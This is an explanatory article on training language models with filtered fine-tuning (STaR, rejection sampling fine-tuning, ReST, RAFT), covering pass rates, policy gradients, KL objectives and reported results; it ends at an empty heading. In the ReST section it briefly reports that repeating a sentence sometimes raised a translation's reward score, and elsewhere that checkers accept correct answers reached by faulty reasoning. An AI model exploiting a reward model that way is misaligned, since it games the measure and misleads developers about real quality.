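# Training language models on their own correct answers

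## Sampling, answer checking and fine-tuning

Filtered fine-tuning is a method for training a language model on its own correct answers. The model answers many questions, usually several times each, and writes out its reasoning before every answer. A program compares the final answers with an answer key and keeps only the responses whose answers match. Ordinary training on those responses makes the model more likely to write similar ones, and the process repeats with the improved model.

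*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), popularized this loop as a way for a model to bootstrap its own reasoning. Developers still use closely related methods called rejection sampling fine-tuning, ReST and RAFT. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world agents that was trained with a round of rejection sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of from texts to copy.

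### A model as a probability distribution

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

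Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. If x is the question and y a response made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, then

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where π stands for the model. So for each question the model defines a probability distribution over every response it could write. The number of these is enormous. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work out that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of only 20 tokens. A *sample* is one complete response drawn from the distribution.

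A language model first learns its probabilities by fitting a large body of text. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability therefore marks a passage as typical, not as correct. The most likely response to a question can be wrong while a less likely one is right, and filtered fine-tuning depends on these less likely correct responses.

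A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" and the model can give only four responses, with these invented probabilities:

| Response | Reasoning | Final answer | Correct? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 12 | yes | 0.20 |
| B | 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so 8 + 4 = 12 | 12 | yes | 0.05 |
| C | 80 − 15 = 65 | 65 | no | 0.50 |
| D | 80 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.3 | 5.3 | no | 0.25 |

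The model's favourite response is C, a mistake. Still, one sample in four is correct, by one route or the other.

How often the model samples correct answers depends partly on a setting called *temperature*. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definition, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and lower values concentrate it on the most likely tokens. As t approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

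Temperature acts on tokens, but its effect is easy to see if each of the four responses is treated as a single token. At t = 0.5, the probability of C rises from 0.50 to 0.70, and the combined probability of A and B drops from 0.25 to 0.12. Greedy decoding would return C every time and never produce a correct response. At t = 2, the probability of a correct response rises to 0.36, but only because the most likely answer to this question is wrong. In a long response, a high temperature also makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, and any one of them can derail the reasoning. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of models that reorder lists of items, uses a typical compromise. It draws eight samples per question at temperature 1 and, at each step, excludes the least likely tokens, those outside the top 95% of the probability.

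### What the checker looks at

Each sample has a *rationale*, which is the written reasoning, and a final answer. The *checker* is the program or answer key used to mark the sample correct (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). In the formal account in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fixed rule extracts the answer from the text, for instance by finding the boxed result, and the mark depends only on that answer.

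A and B therefore earn the same reward, as would any other text ending in 12. The probability that the model answers "12" is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end in 12, whether or not their reasoning is sound. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that such a reward reinforces any reasoning trace that leads to a correct answer. A fifth response with two errors that happened to cancel would also pass, and such a sample is called a *false positive*. Zelikman and colleagues accept this risk because they assume that rationales ending in correct answers are better on average than those ending in wrong ones.

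What counts as a correct answer varies with the task. For the software repairs that Slinko and colleagues study, the checker runs tests on the submitted code. In the list-reordering work, a sample passes only if it puts the right item first and includes a complete rationale, though a complete rationale can still be nonsense. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* checked the answers and also favoured questions on which the retained samples agreed with one another, on the view that agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

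### Pass rate and pass@k

The *pass rate*, written p, is the probability that one sample from the model answers a given question correctly. In the four-answer example, p = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The pass rate depends on both the model and the question, so training changes it, and the same model can have a pass rate near 1 on one question and near 0 on another.

A related quantity, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

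pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.25, this gives 0.25 for one sample, 0.68 for four and 0.90 for eight. In filtered fine-tuning, it is the chance that k attempts at a question yield at least one answer to train on. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, eight attempts produce a correct answer less than 1% of the time.

In practice nobody knows p, and researchers estimate pass@k from a batch of n samples of which c turn out correct. The usual formula, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the paper by Chen and colleagues on the code model Codex, is

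1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Take eight samples with two correct, and k = 4. There are 70 groups of four, 15 of them contain only failures, and the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. On this draw the formula overshoots the true 0.68, but over many draws of eight it averages out to exactly that. The samples must be independent, and there must be at least k of them: *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k.

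### Fine-tuning on given texts

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on chosen pairs of question and response. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, so as to increase

log π(y₁ | x₁) + log π(y₂ | x₂) + … + log π(yₙ | xₙ),

where the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) now stand for whole questions and whole responses. This sum is the *log-likelihood* of the training set. The logarithm is convenient because it turns the long product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token. It does not change which responses are likelier than which. Response A has a log-likelihood of log 0.20, about −1.61; if training lifts its probability to 0.30, the figure rises to about −1.20.

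The *gradient* of log π(y | x), written ∇log π(y | x), is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases that log-likelihood fastest. Training consists of many small steps along such gradients, each computed on a handful of examples.

The simplest parameters for the toy model are four scores, one for each response, which softmax turns into the probabilities in the table. The gradient of log π(A) with respect to A's own score is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. With respect to each of the other scores, it is minus that response's probability: −0.05 for B, −0.50 for C and −0.25 for D. A fine-tuning step on A therefore lowers C's score sharply, even though the step doesn't use C as an example, because the four probabilities must sum to 1. It also lowers B's score slightly, although B is correct.

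### Policy gradient

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which needs texts to imitate, reinforcement learning needs only a reward, and it tries to maximize the expected reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on a question is the pass rate p, so training should follow the gradient ∇p. Backpropagation can't compute this gradient directly, because the checker is an ordinary program with no gradient and the text is produced by a series of random draws from the model's probabilities.

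A small fact from calculus gets around this. The derivative of log p is 1/p times the derivative of p, and therefore

∇p = p × ∇log p.

The same holds for the probability of any single response. The pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of the correct responses, so

∇p = sum over correct y of ∇π(y | x) = sum over correct y of π(y | x) × ∇log π(y | x).

Each term is now weighted by π(y | x), so the sum is an average over the model's own samples. If r(y) is the reward, ∇p is the average of r(y) × ∇log π(y | x). To estimate it, one draws samples, runs the checker, multiplies each sample's gradient by its reward and takes the mean. These updates are called *policy gradients* because the model is called a "policy" in reinforcement learning. The simplest version is Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992.

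In the four-answer example only A and B contribute. In the order A, B, C, D, the gradient of log π(A) is (0.80, −0.05, −0.50, −0.25) and that of log π(B) is (−0.20, 0.95, −0.50, −0.25). Weighting them by 0.20 and 0.05 and adding gives

∇p = (0.15, 0.0375, −0.125, −0.0625),

which is also what one gets by differentiating π(A) + π(B) directly. The scores of both correct responses go up and those of both wrong ones go down, although C and D entered the sum with a reward of zero.

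Each term contains the same ∇log π(y | x) that supervised fine-tuning uses. Davis and Recht (2025) remark in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained has written the outputs itself. Zelikman and colleagues similarly present STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient in which a reward of zero filters out incorrect answers.

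It is only an approximation partly because of where the samples come from. The average above is over samples from the current model, and training on such samples is *on-policy*. Training on samples from an earlier or a different model is *off-policy*. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background*, a chapter of an online textbook on training models from human feedback, notes that reinforcement learning reserves "on-policy" for data from the exact current model, while work on preference tuning uses the term more loosely, to include data from the model as it was at the start of the training run.

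Filtered fine-tuning is usually on-policy only in the stretched sense. In the list-reordering study, a frozen model wrote all the samples, and training then made two passes over the accepted ones. The paper describes this step as "ordinary offline likelihood training". In the toy case, a large stored set would hold about four copies of A for every B. If training doubled A's probability to 0.40 and left B at 0.05, fresh samples would contain eight copies of A for every B, but the stored set would still hold four because it was sampled before the change.

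### Why the method appeals

The main attraction of filtered fine-tuning is that it needs little data. To teach reasoning by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a developer needs a question, an expert's rationale and an answer for every example, and people who write good rationales are expensive. Filtered fine-tuning doesn't need a rationale for every example. For CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, Zelikman and colleagues had 9,741 training questions with known answers and only ten example rationales, which they placed in the prompt to show the model the format. Nobody had to grade the rationales the model wrote. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* similarly used the method to add worked reasoning to a collection of questions that had only answers.

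The method is also easy to run. Sampling and checking happen before training starts, so the training program receives an ordinary file of questions and responses. Zelikman and colleagues could use the public fine-tuning script for GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. They list compatibility with "standard LLM training machinery" among the method's advantages. For a team without its own reinforcement learning system, this probably matters as much as the savings on data.

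The model must already produce correct answers some of the time. Davis and Recht observe that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, there is no data to fine-tune on, and that no refinement of the policy gradient solves this. A question with no correct samples drops out of the training set. With eight samples per question, this happens about one time in ten at a pass rate of 0.25 and every time at a pass rate of zero.

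## The STaR loop and its variants

STaR samples rationales and answers from a model, checks the answers, and fine-tunes on the correct ones. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR shows it the right answer and has it generate a rationale that leads there. This recovers some questions that would otherwise drop out of the training set. Later methods differ mainly in how many samples they draw, which correct ones they keep, and which model they train in the next round.

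### One round of STaR

Zelikman and colleagues start with a pretrained model M, a large set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples that include rationales. Each round uses the model produced by the round before, and the first round uses M itself. A round has five steps:

1. Put the worked examples in front of every question and have the current model write a rationale and an answer.
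2. Do the same again with the correct answer added to the prompt as a hint.
3. Keep each sample from step 1 that ends in the correct answer.
4. For the questions missed in step 1, keep the sample from step 2 if it ends in the correct answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model M on everything kept, with the hints removed. The resulting model answers the questions in the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy levels off. Steps 2 and 4 are the part called *rationalization*, and the algorithm also runs without them.

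STaR puts worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) and takes one sample per question by greedy decoding. Using greedy decoding makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but the model explores only the reasoning it already favours. In the four-answer example, greedy decoding returns C, which is wrong, so the percentage question counts as missed even though its pass rate is 0.25.

If we added the hint that the answer is 12 and it worked perfectly, the model would generate only responses ending in 12. A would have a probability of 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 and B would have 0.20, so greedy decoding would return A. Step 5 would then train the model on A paired with the original question, as if the model had produced A without the hint. A real hint only approximates this. The model can also write an irrelevant rationale and copy the 12 at the end, and the checker would accept it.

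The hint has to suit the task. For the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues wrote "CORRECT" beside the right option in both the worked examples and the new question. For addition, they put the correct sum before the model's working. They warn that a suitable hint may be harder to devise for other tasks.

Step 5 restarts from M each round to avoid overfitting. The algorithm discards the fine-tuned parameters after they generate the next training set, so each round improves the next only through those samples. By default, training ran for 40 steps in the first round and increased by 20% each round after that, because slower training early on gave better final models.

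### Why the loop stalls without hints

Without rationalization, the training set contains only questions that the model already answers correctly. If the model solves the same questions with the same rationales as in the previous round, step 5 trains the original model on the same data again. This produces much the same model, so the next round yields no new training data either.

A missed question can still enter the training set if training on other questions leads the model to answer it correctly. In the example, training on other percentage problems might make response A, which multiplies by 0.15, more likely. If the probabilities of the other three responses fall proportionally, greedy decoding switches from C to A, and the question enters the training set, only once A's probability passes about 0.385, nearly double its starting value.

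In the addition experiments without hints, the model generally did badly at adding n-digit numbers until it did well with numbers one digit shorter, so accuracy rose in stages. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, though not equally well.

Drawing more samples is another way to get correct answers to missed questions. Eight ordinary samples would include a correct answer to the percentage question 90% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using hints and got worse models, partly because more correct answers came with bad reasoning. Ten samples also take about ten times as long to generate as one. The later methods nevertheless use repeated sampling without hints.

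### The 2022 results

All the main experiments used GPT-J, which is far weaker than current models, so the differences between training methods are more informative than the scores.

| Test set | GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR without rationalization | STaR with rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The addition task used numbers of one to five digits, and the rationale was a digit-by-digit calculation with carries. Each round used 10,000 sums from a pool of 50,000. At the start, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without rationales. In another run, the researchers added longer sums around the twentieth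 round. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than any it had trained on, but training became less stable.

On CommonsenseQA, few-shot prompting with rationales gave 36.6% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. STaR with rationalization reached 72.5%, almost matching the 73.0% of GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger and fine-tuned to answer directly. These are development-set scores, because the test answers were withheld, and they are the best scores after accuracy levelled off. Choosing the best round on that same set probably inflates STaR's score slightly.

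Including worked examples in the fine-tuning prompts mattered about as much as rationalization. Leaving them out lowered the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 60.9% without rationalization, and from 72.5% to 69.9% with it. Rationalization therefore raised the score by 9.0 points when the examples were missing and by 3.7 when they were present.

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. STaR scored nearly twice as high on it as direct fine-tuning, but rationalization added only 0.6 points, or about eight of the 1,319 test questions. The version with rationalization also ran for ten more rounds, so rationalization may not have caused even that small gain.

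The makeup of the training sets helps explain the difference between the two tasks. On CommonsenseQA, the final model solved 78.2% of the training questions without hints, and hints added another 8.5%, about two in five of those it had missed. On GSM8K, it solved 28.2% without hints, and hints added 0.5%, fewer than one in a hundred of those it had missed. Justifying a given option in a sentence or two is probably much easier for a small model than finding several calculations that lead to a given number.

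GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not bootstrap even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the starting model must do better than chance with few-shot prompting. The success rate can still be very low if there are enough questions. GPT-J initially solved fewer than 20 of the about 2,000 two-digit sums in a round.

### Four later versions

Four methods published in 2023 keep the basic loop but drop the hints, and two of them use a checker. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied *rejection sampling fine-tuning* to GSM8K. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used *ReST-EM* on competition mathematics and programming. They derived the method from expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure.

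The other two methods score each sample with a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human judgements. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) tested ReST on machine translation. In *RAFT* (short for reward-ranked fine-tuning), Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the method to train a chat model.

| | STaR | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | ReST | ReST-EM | RAFT |
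|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per question in a round | 1, plus 1 with a hint | 100 | 25 to 1,000 | 32 or 64 | 8, 16 or 32 |
| Samples kept | correct | correct, with valid arithmetic | above a rising score threshold | correct | highest-scoring |
| Removal of duplicates | not needed | one per list of equations | none | none | not needed |
| Cap per question | 1 | none | none | 10 | 1 |
| Rounds of sampling | until accuracy levels off | 1 | 1 or 2 | up to 3 | about 10 to 18 |
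| Model trained in each round | original | original | latest | original | latest |
| Human-written solutions in the training set | no | yes | yes | no | no |

### Distinct solutions and easy questions

One correct sample per question shows the model only one way to reach the answer. To collect more, Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Meta's openly available LLaMA models on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Each fine-tuned model then generated 100 samples for every training question at temperature 0.7. A program discarded samples with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic.

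Many of the remaining samples were near copies, so the researchers kept one for each distinct list of equations. In the percentage example, 100 samples would include about 20 copies of A and five of B. A uses the equation 0.15 × 80 = 12 and B uses 8 + 4 = 12, so one copy of each would be kept. This changes the ratio of A to B from 4:1 to 1:1, which gives the rarer method more influence on training. The rule treats 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different equations.

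The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 53 correct samples per question but only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. Adding these samples to the human-written solutions and fine-tuning the original model raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged about 89 correct samples per question but only 2.78 distinct lists, and its accuracy barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.5%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it had memorized the human solutions and mostly repeated them.

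Keeping all duplicates gave similar accuracy and took much longer to train. Having more distinct solutions helped, but these became harder to find as sampling went on. Doubling the samples from 50 to 100 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of distinct solutions per problem from 3.94 to 5.25.

Repeated sampling also skews the training set towards easy questions. With 32 samples per question, a question with a pass rate of 0.25 yields eight correct samples on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.90 yields about 29. ReST-EM keeps at most ten per question, which reduces the imbalance from roughly 29:8 to 10:8.

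RAFT keeps only the highest-scoring sample for each prompt, so every prompt counts equally. RAFT's reward model can rank the samples even when all of them are poor, whereas a checker that gives only 0 or 1 cannot rank a group of failures. RAFT therefore always has something to train on.

### Filtering with scores

A score lets the developer raise the standard as training proceeds. In ReST's "Grow" step, the current model writes many translations of each sentence and the reward model scores them. In the "Improve" step, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, with thresholds such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each uses a smaller, higher-scoring part of the same data, so one round of sampling supplies several rounds of training.

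On a German-to-English test, ordinary supervised training gave an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Adding the unfiltered samples to the training data raised this to 71.9, so extra data alone helped little. Four Improve steps raised the reward to 77.8, and a second Grow step followed by three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step.

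The reward model measured translation quality imperfectly. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model and favoured a single Grow step. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's reward score.

Raising the threshold doesn't help when the checker marks answers only right or wrong. In the percentage example, A and B score 1 and the other two responses score 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same samples. Singh and colleagues use this point to explain why ReST-EM needs only one filter.

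RAFT started with a LLaMA model already fine-tuned on preferred responses from a set of conversations. In each round it took 2,048 prompts, sampled several responses to each, and trained the current model on the best ones. With 32 responses per prompt, the average reward rose from 0.772 to 2.294, compared with 2.077 for the PPO model in the main comparison. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT on 66, PPO on 14 and neither on 20.

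The result was closer against a PPO model with a weaker penalty for departing from its starting point, at 44 to 32 with 24 ties. Memory limits forced Dong and colleagues to train PPO with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

### More rounds, and where to start them

Instead of running a second round, which requires another full pass of sampling, a developer could draw more samples in the first. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model. One round with three times the usual number of samples reached 40.3% accuracy, while the normal procedure reached 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three.

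This suggests that samples from the improved model help more than additional samples from the original. But the margin is small, and each result seems to come from a single run. In another of the paper's experiments, using 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than using 2,000, which the researchers attributed to chance variation in fine-tuning.

Extra rounds can also lower test accuracy, as the second round did on APPS, a set of programming problems, while training accuracy kept rising. APPS supplied only 2,342 training questions, compared with 7,500 for MATH, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to this small set.

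They also tested whether each round should start from the original model or from the latest one. The choice made little difference on APPS, but starting from the original gave much better results on HumanEval, a programming test not used in training. Restarting seems to protect abilities that the training questions do not cover. ReST keeps training the latest model and mixes in human-written translations to prevent it from drifting too far.

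ReST-EM improved the larger PaLM 2 model on MATH slightly more than the smaller one, by 6.34 points against 5.94, whereas rejection sampling fine-tuning did not improve the largest LLaMA model it was tried on. The MATH problems are harder than those used with rejection sampling fine-tuning, and ReST-EM does not first fine-tune the model on human solutions. Both differences probably left more solutions for the larger model to find that it had not memorized.

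Singh and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with human ones. Using about 5,000 MATH questions, they trained one model on a human-written solution to each question and another on a randomly chosen correct solution from PaLM 2 itself. The model-written solutions gave better results, possibly because they were closer to what the model would already write. In preliminary tests, rationalization did less well and greatly increased false positives, so they left it out.

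### Samples from other models

The filtered samples do not have to come from the model being trained. Yuan and colleagues pooled samples from four LLaMA models and obtained nearly 13 distinct solutions per question. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.3% on GSM8K after training on this pool, compared with 41.7% after training on its own samples. More than half of the widely quoted improvement from 35.9% to 49.3% therefore came from adding other models' samples.

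Singh and colleagues likewise found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own. In the RAFT experiments, GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, reached an average reward of 0.739 when trained on LLaMA's best responses, but only 0.210 when trained on its own.

The name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" now covers training on a model's own correct answers and training on another model's. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes it as a method in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the samples and only those with correct answers are kept. This is *distillation*, the transfer of skills from a stronger model to a weaker one. The fine-tuning step is identical, but the student doesn't need to be able to solve the questions itself.

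### In recent training pipelines

In recent models, filtered fine-tuning often comes after reinforcement learning has already made the model good at reasoning. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its training had four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with a reward for keeping to one language.
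3. Rejection sampling from the resulting model, followed by supervised fine-tuning.
4. More reinforcement learning, for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

The third stage used about 800,000 samples. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how several research projects developed, reports that 600,000 were for reasoning and 200,000 were for writing, role-playing and other general tasks.

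The model's reasoning ability came mainly from reinforcement learning rather than from this stage. An earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. Fine-tuning on selected samples together with general data let DeepSeek keep the reasoning and broaden the model's other abilities. STaR, by contrast, improved its model only by training on filtered samples.

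Other developers followed the same recipe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 series and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as examples.

*ReST-RL* (2025) combines filtering and reinforcement learning more closely. It uses rewards to select the openings of earlier samples, then has the model write new endings for them. The model trains on the new endings rather than imitating the old samples, using a form of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each sample against others for the same question. This did better than ordinary GRPO on several programming benchmarks.

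*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, Tencent's July 2026 report, describes a more recent pipeline similar to DeepSeek's. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four samples for each question in a large collection that had answers but no rationales. Each sample's answer had to earn a high enough reward, and a second language model rejected rationales that were incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. About a million examples passed the filters.

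Four samples is far fewer than the hundred that Yuan and colleagues drew, but a strong model needs fewer attempts to produce a correct answer. At a pass rate of 0.7, four independent samples all fail less than 1% of the time.

Tencent's developers fine-tuned the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, rather than the model that had written the samples, on the million examples and the remaining questions that had only answers. They reasoned that reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of the later model's responses and that training it further would preserve that narrowness. As in STaR, the improvement carried over only through the samples.

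They ran this cycle once, which they found sufficient, then began a second stage of reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of the model in that stage, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as locating objects, and the other mainly on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and then merged the two. The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the strongest competitor of similar size. These averages compare complete models, so they don't measure how much the filtered fine-tuning contributed.

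## What the filtered loss optimises

Filtered fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the samples that passed the checker. This differs slightly from the developer's goal, which is a higher pass rate. For a single question the two goals agree, at least at first, because the fine-tuning gradient points in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. With many questions, training also has to balance one question's pass rate against another's, and the weight each question gets depends on how the developer assembles the training set.

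### From a 0/1 reward to a log-likelihood

With a 0/1 reward, a policy gradient uses only the log-likelihood gradients of correct samples. Zelikman and colleagues could therefore present STaR, which decodes greedily and takes several gradient steps on the same batch, as an approximation to a policy gradient method. They left a closer study of the link to later work.

One difference between filtered fine-tuning and a policy gradient is the divisor. Suppose the model answers the percentage question 1,000 times and gets it right 250 times. A policy gradient adds up the 250 gradients and divides by 1,000. Fine-tuning on the correct samples divides by 250, so the result is four times as large:

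(0.15, 0.0375, −0.125, −0.0625) / 0.25 = (0.60, 0.15, −0.50, −0.25).

Dividing ∇p by p gives the gradient of log p. In general,

∇log p = ∇p / p = sum over correct y of [π(y | x) / p] × ∇log π(y | x).

The fraction π(y | x) / p is the probability of drawing y given that the sample is correct, which is 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. The sum is therefore the average gradient over the correct samples. Davis and Recht derive this identity for rejection sampling. It is also the first theorem of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which bases a training method called MaxRL on it.

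The identity needs at least one correct sample. Davis and Recht note that a program can guarantee this by sampling until it has a fixed number of correct responses, and the average gradient is then an unbiased estimate of ∇log p. But hard questions need far more samples. A correct response takes four attempts on average at a pass rate of 0.25 and a thousand at 0.001. Most developers instead draw a fixed number of samples, N, and skip the question if all of them fail.

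### How much each question counts

With N samples, the chance of at least one correct response is pass@N. If there is one, the average gradient over the correct samples is ∇log p in expectation. If there is none, the question contributes nothing. The expected contribution is therefore

[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] × ∇log p = {[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / p} × ∇p.

Other methods also multiply ∇p by a weight that depends only on the pass rate p, so comparing their weights is a convenient way to compare the methods. Plain expected reward has a weight of 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for 0/1 rewards, so in large groups of samples its weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

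| Objective | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood, log p | 1/p | 1.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Average over the correct samples among N = 10 | [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p | 1.1 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10.1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row. Expected reward and GRPO give equal weight to an easy question with p = 0.9 and a hard one with p = 0.1. The log-likelihood gives the hard question nine times the weight of the easy one, and averaging over the correct samples among ten gives it about six times. This last weight can never exceed N, so it is only 9.6 for the question with p = 0.01, where ten attempts usually produce no correct answer to train on.

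These figures assume that training averages within each question first. Developers often pool all the correct samples in one file instead. Ten samples of each question then yield about nine correct answers to the easy question and one to the hard question. This nine-to-one ratio cancels the factor 1/p, so the two questions get equal weights on ∇p. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that, in general, the gradient on pooled successes at the first training step is the gradient of the overall success rate divided by that rate. The same samples can therefore initially push the model towards a higher average pass rate or a higher average log p, depending only on how the training program averages them.

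The 2023 methods fall at different points on this scale. ReST-EM keeps at most ten correct samples per question, which limits the easy questions most and moves the objective part of the way from p towards log p. RAFT keeps one sample per prompt, so with a 0/1 checker every solved question gets the same share, as in the third row of the table.

STaR also keeps one sample per question, but it draws only one. For N = 1 the weight is exactly 1, so if STaR sampled at random, it would optimise the expected reward, as Zelikman and colleagues intended. STaR's greedy decoding prevents this, because each question then counts either fully or not at all, whatever its pass rate.

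There is another way to see what extra samples do. The logarithm has the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

and (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k samples all fail. Cutting the series off after N terms gives, apart from a constant,

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@N/N.

The second theorem of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* states that averaging over only the correct samples out of N follows the gradient of exactly this sum. The first term of the sum is the expected reward. In ordinary policy-gradient training, drawing more samples per question only makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but here it also adds terms to the objective that reward the model for occasionally succeeding on hard questions.

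### The distribution that training aims at

All of this describes the first training step, after which the stored samples are off-policy. Russo shows that REINFORCE is the special case in which the program draws fresh samples after every step. If it takes many steps on the same samples instead, training heads for a fixed target, which is the old model's distribution of responses given that they are correct:

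π₊(y | x) = π(y | x) / p for correct y, and 0 for wrong y.

In the four-answer example, one exact round would therefore raise the pass rate from 0.25 to 1. A would have probability 0.80 and B 0.20, keeping their ratio at four to one.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe the same target as the original model with the wrong answers filtered out. Of all the distributions that always answer correctly, it is the closest to the original model. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

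KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over y of P(y) × log[P(y) / Q(y)],

which is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q assigns less probability to what P produces. The divergence of the target from the original toy model is log 4, or 1.39. Putting all the probability on A would give 1.61, and so would splitting it evenly between A and B.

Fine-tuning on the filtered samples minimizes the *forward* KL divergence, KL(π₊ ‖ model), in which the target π₊ comes first. This divergence equals a constant minus the average log-likelihood of the correct samples, so it falls as their likelihood rises. It is −log p before training, again 1.39, and reaches zero when the model matches π₊ exactly.

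The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence affects which errors it penalises most. If training produces a model that always gives response A, the forward KL is infinite because the model can no longer produce B, while the reverse KL is only 0.22. If training instead leaves a quarter of the probability on wrong answers and gives A 0.60 and B 0.15, the forward KL is 0.29 and the reverse KL is infinite. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that policy-gradient methods with a penalty for drifting from the original model minimise a reverse KL to a softened version of the target, and that this is why models trained this way lose variety.

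### Expectation-maximization

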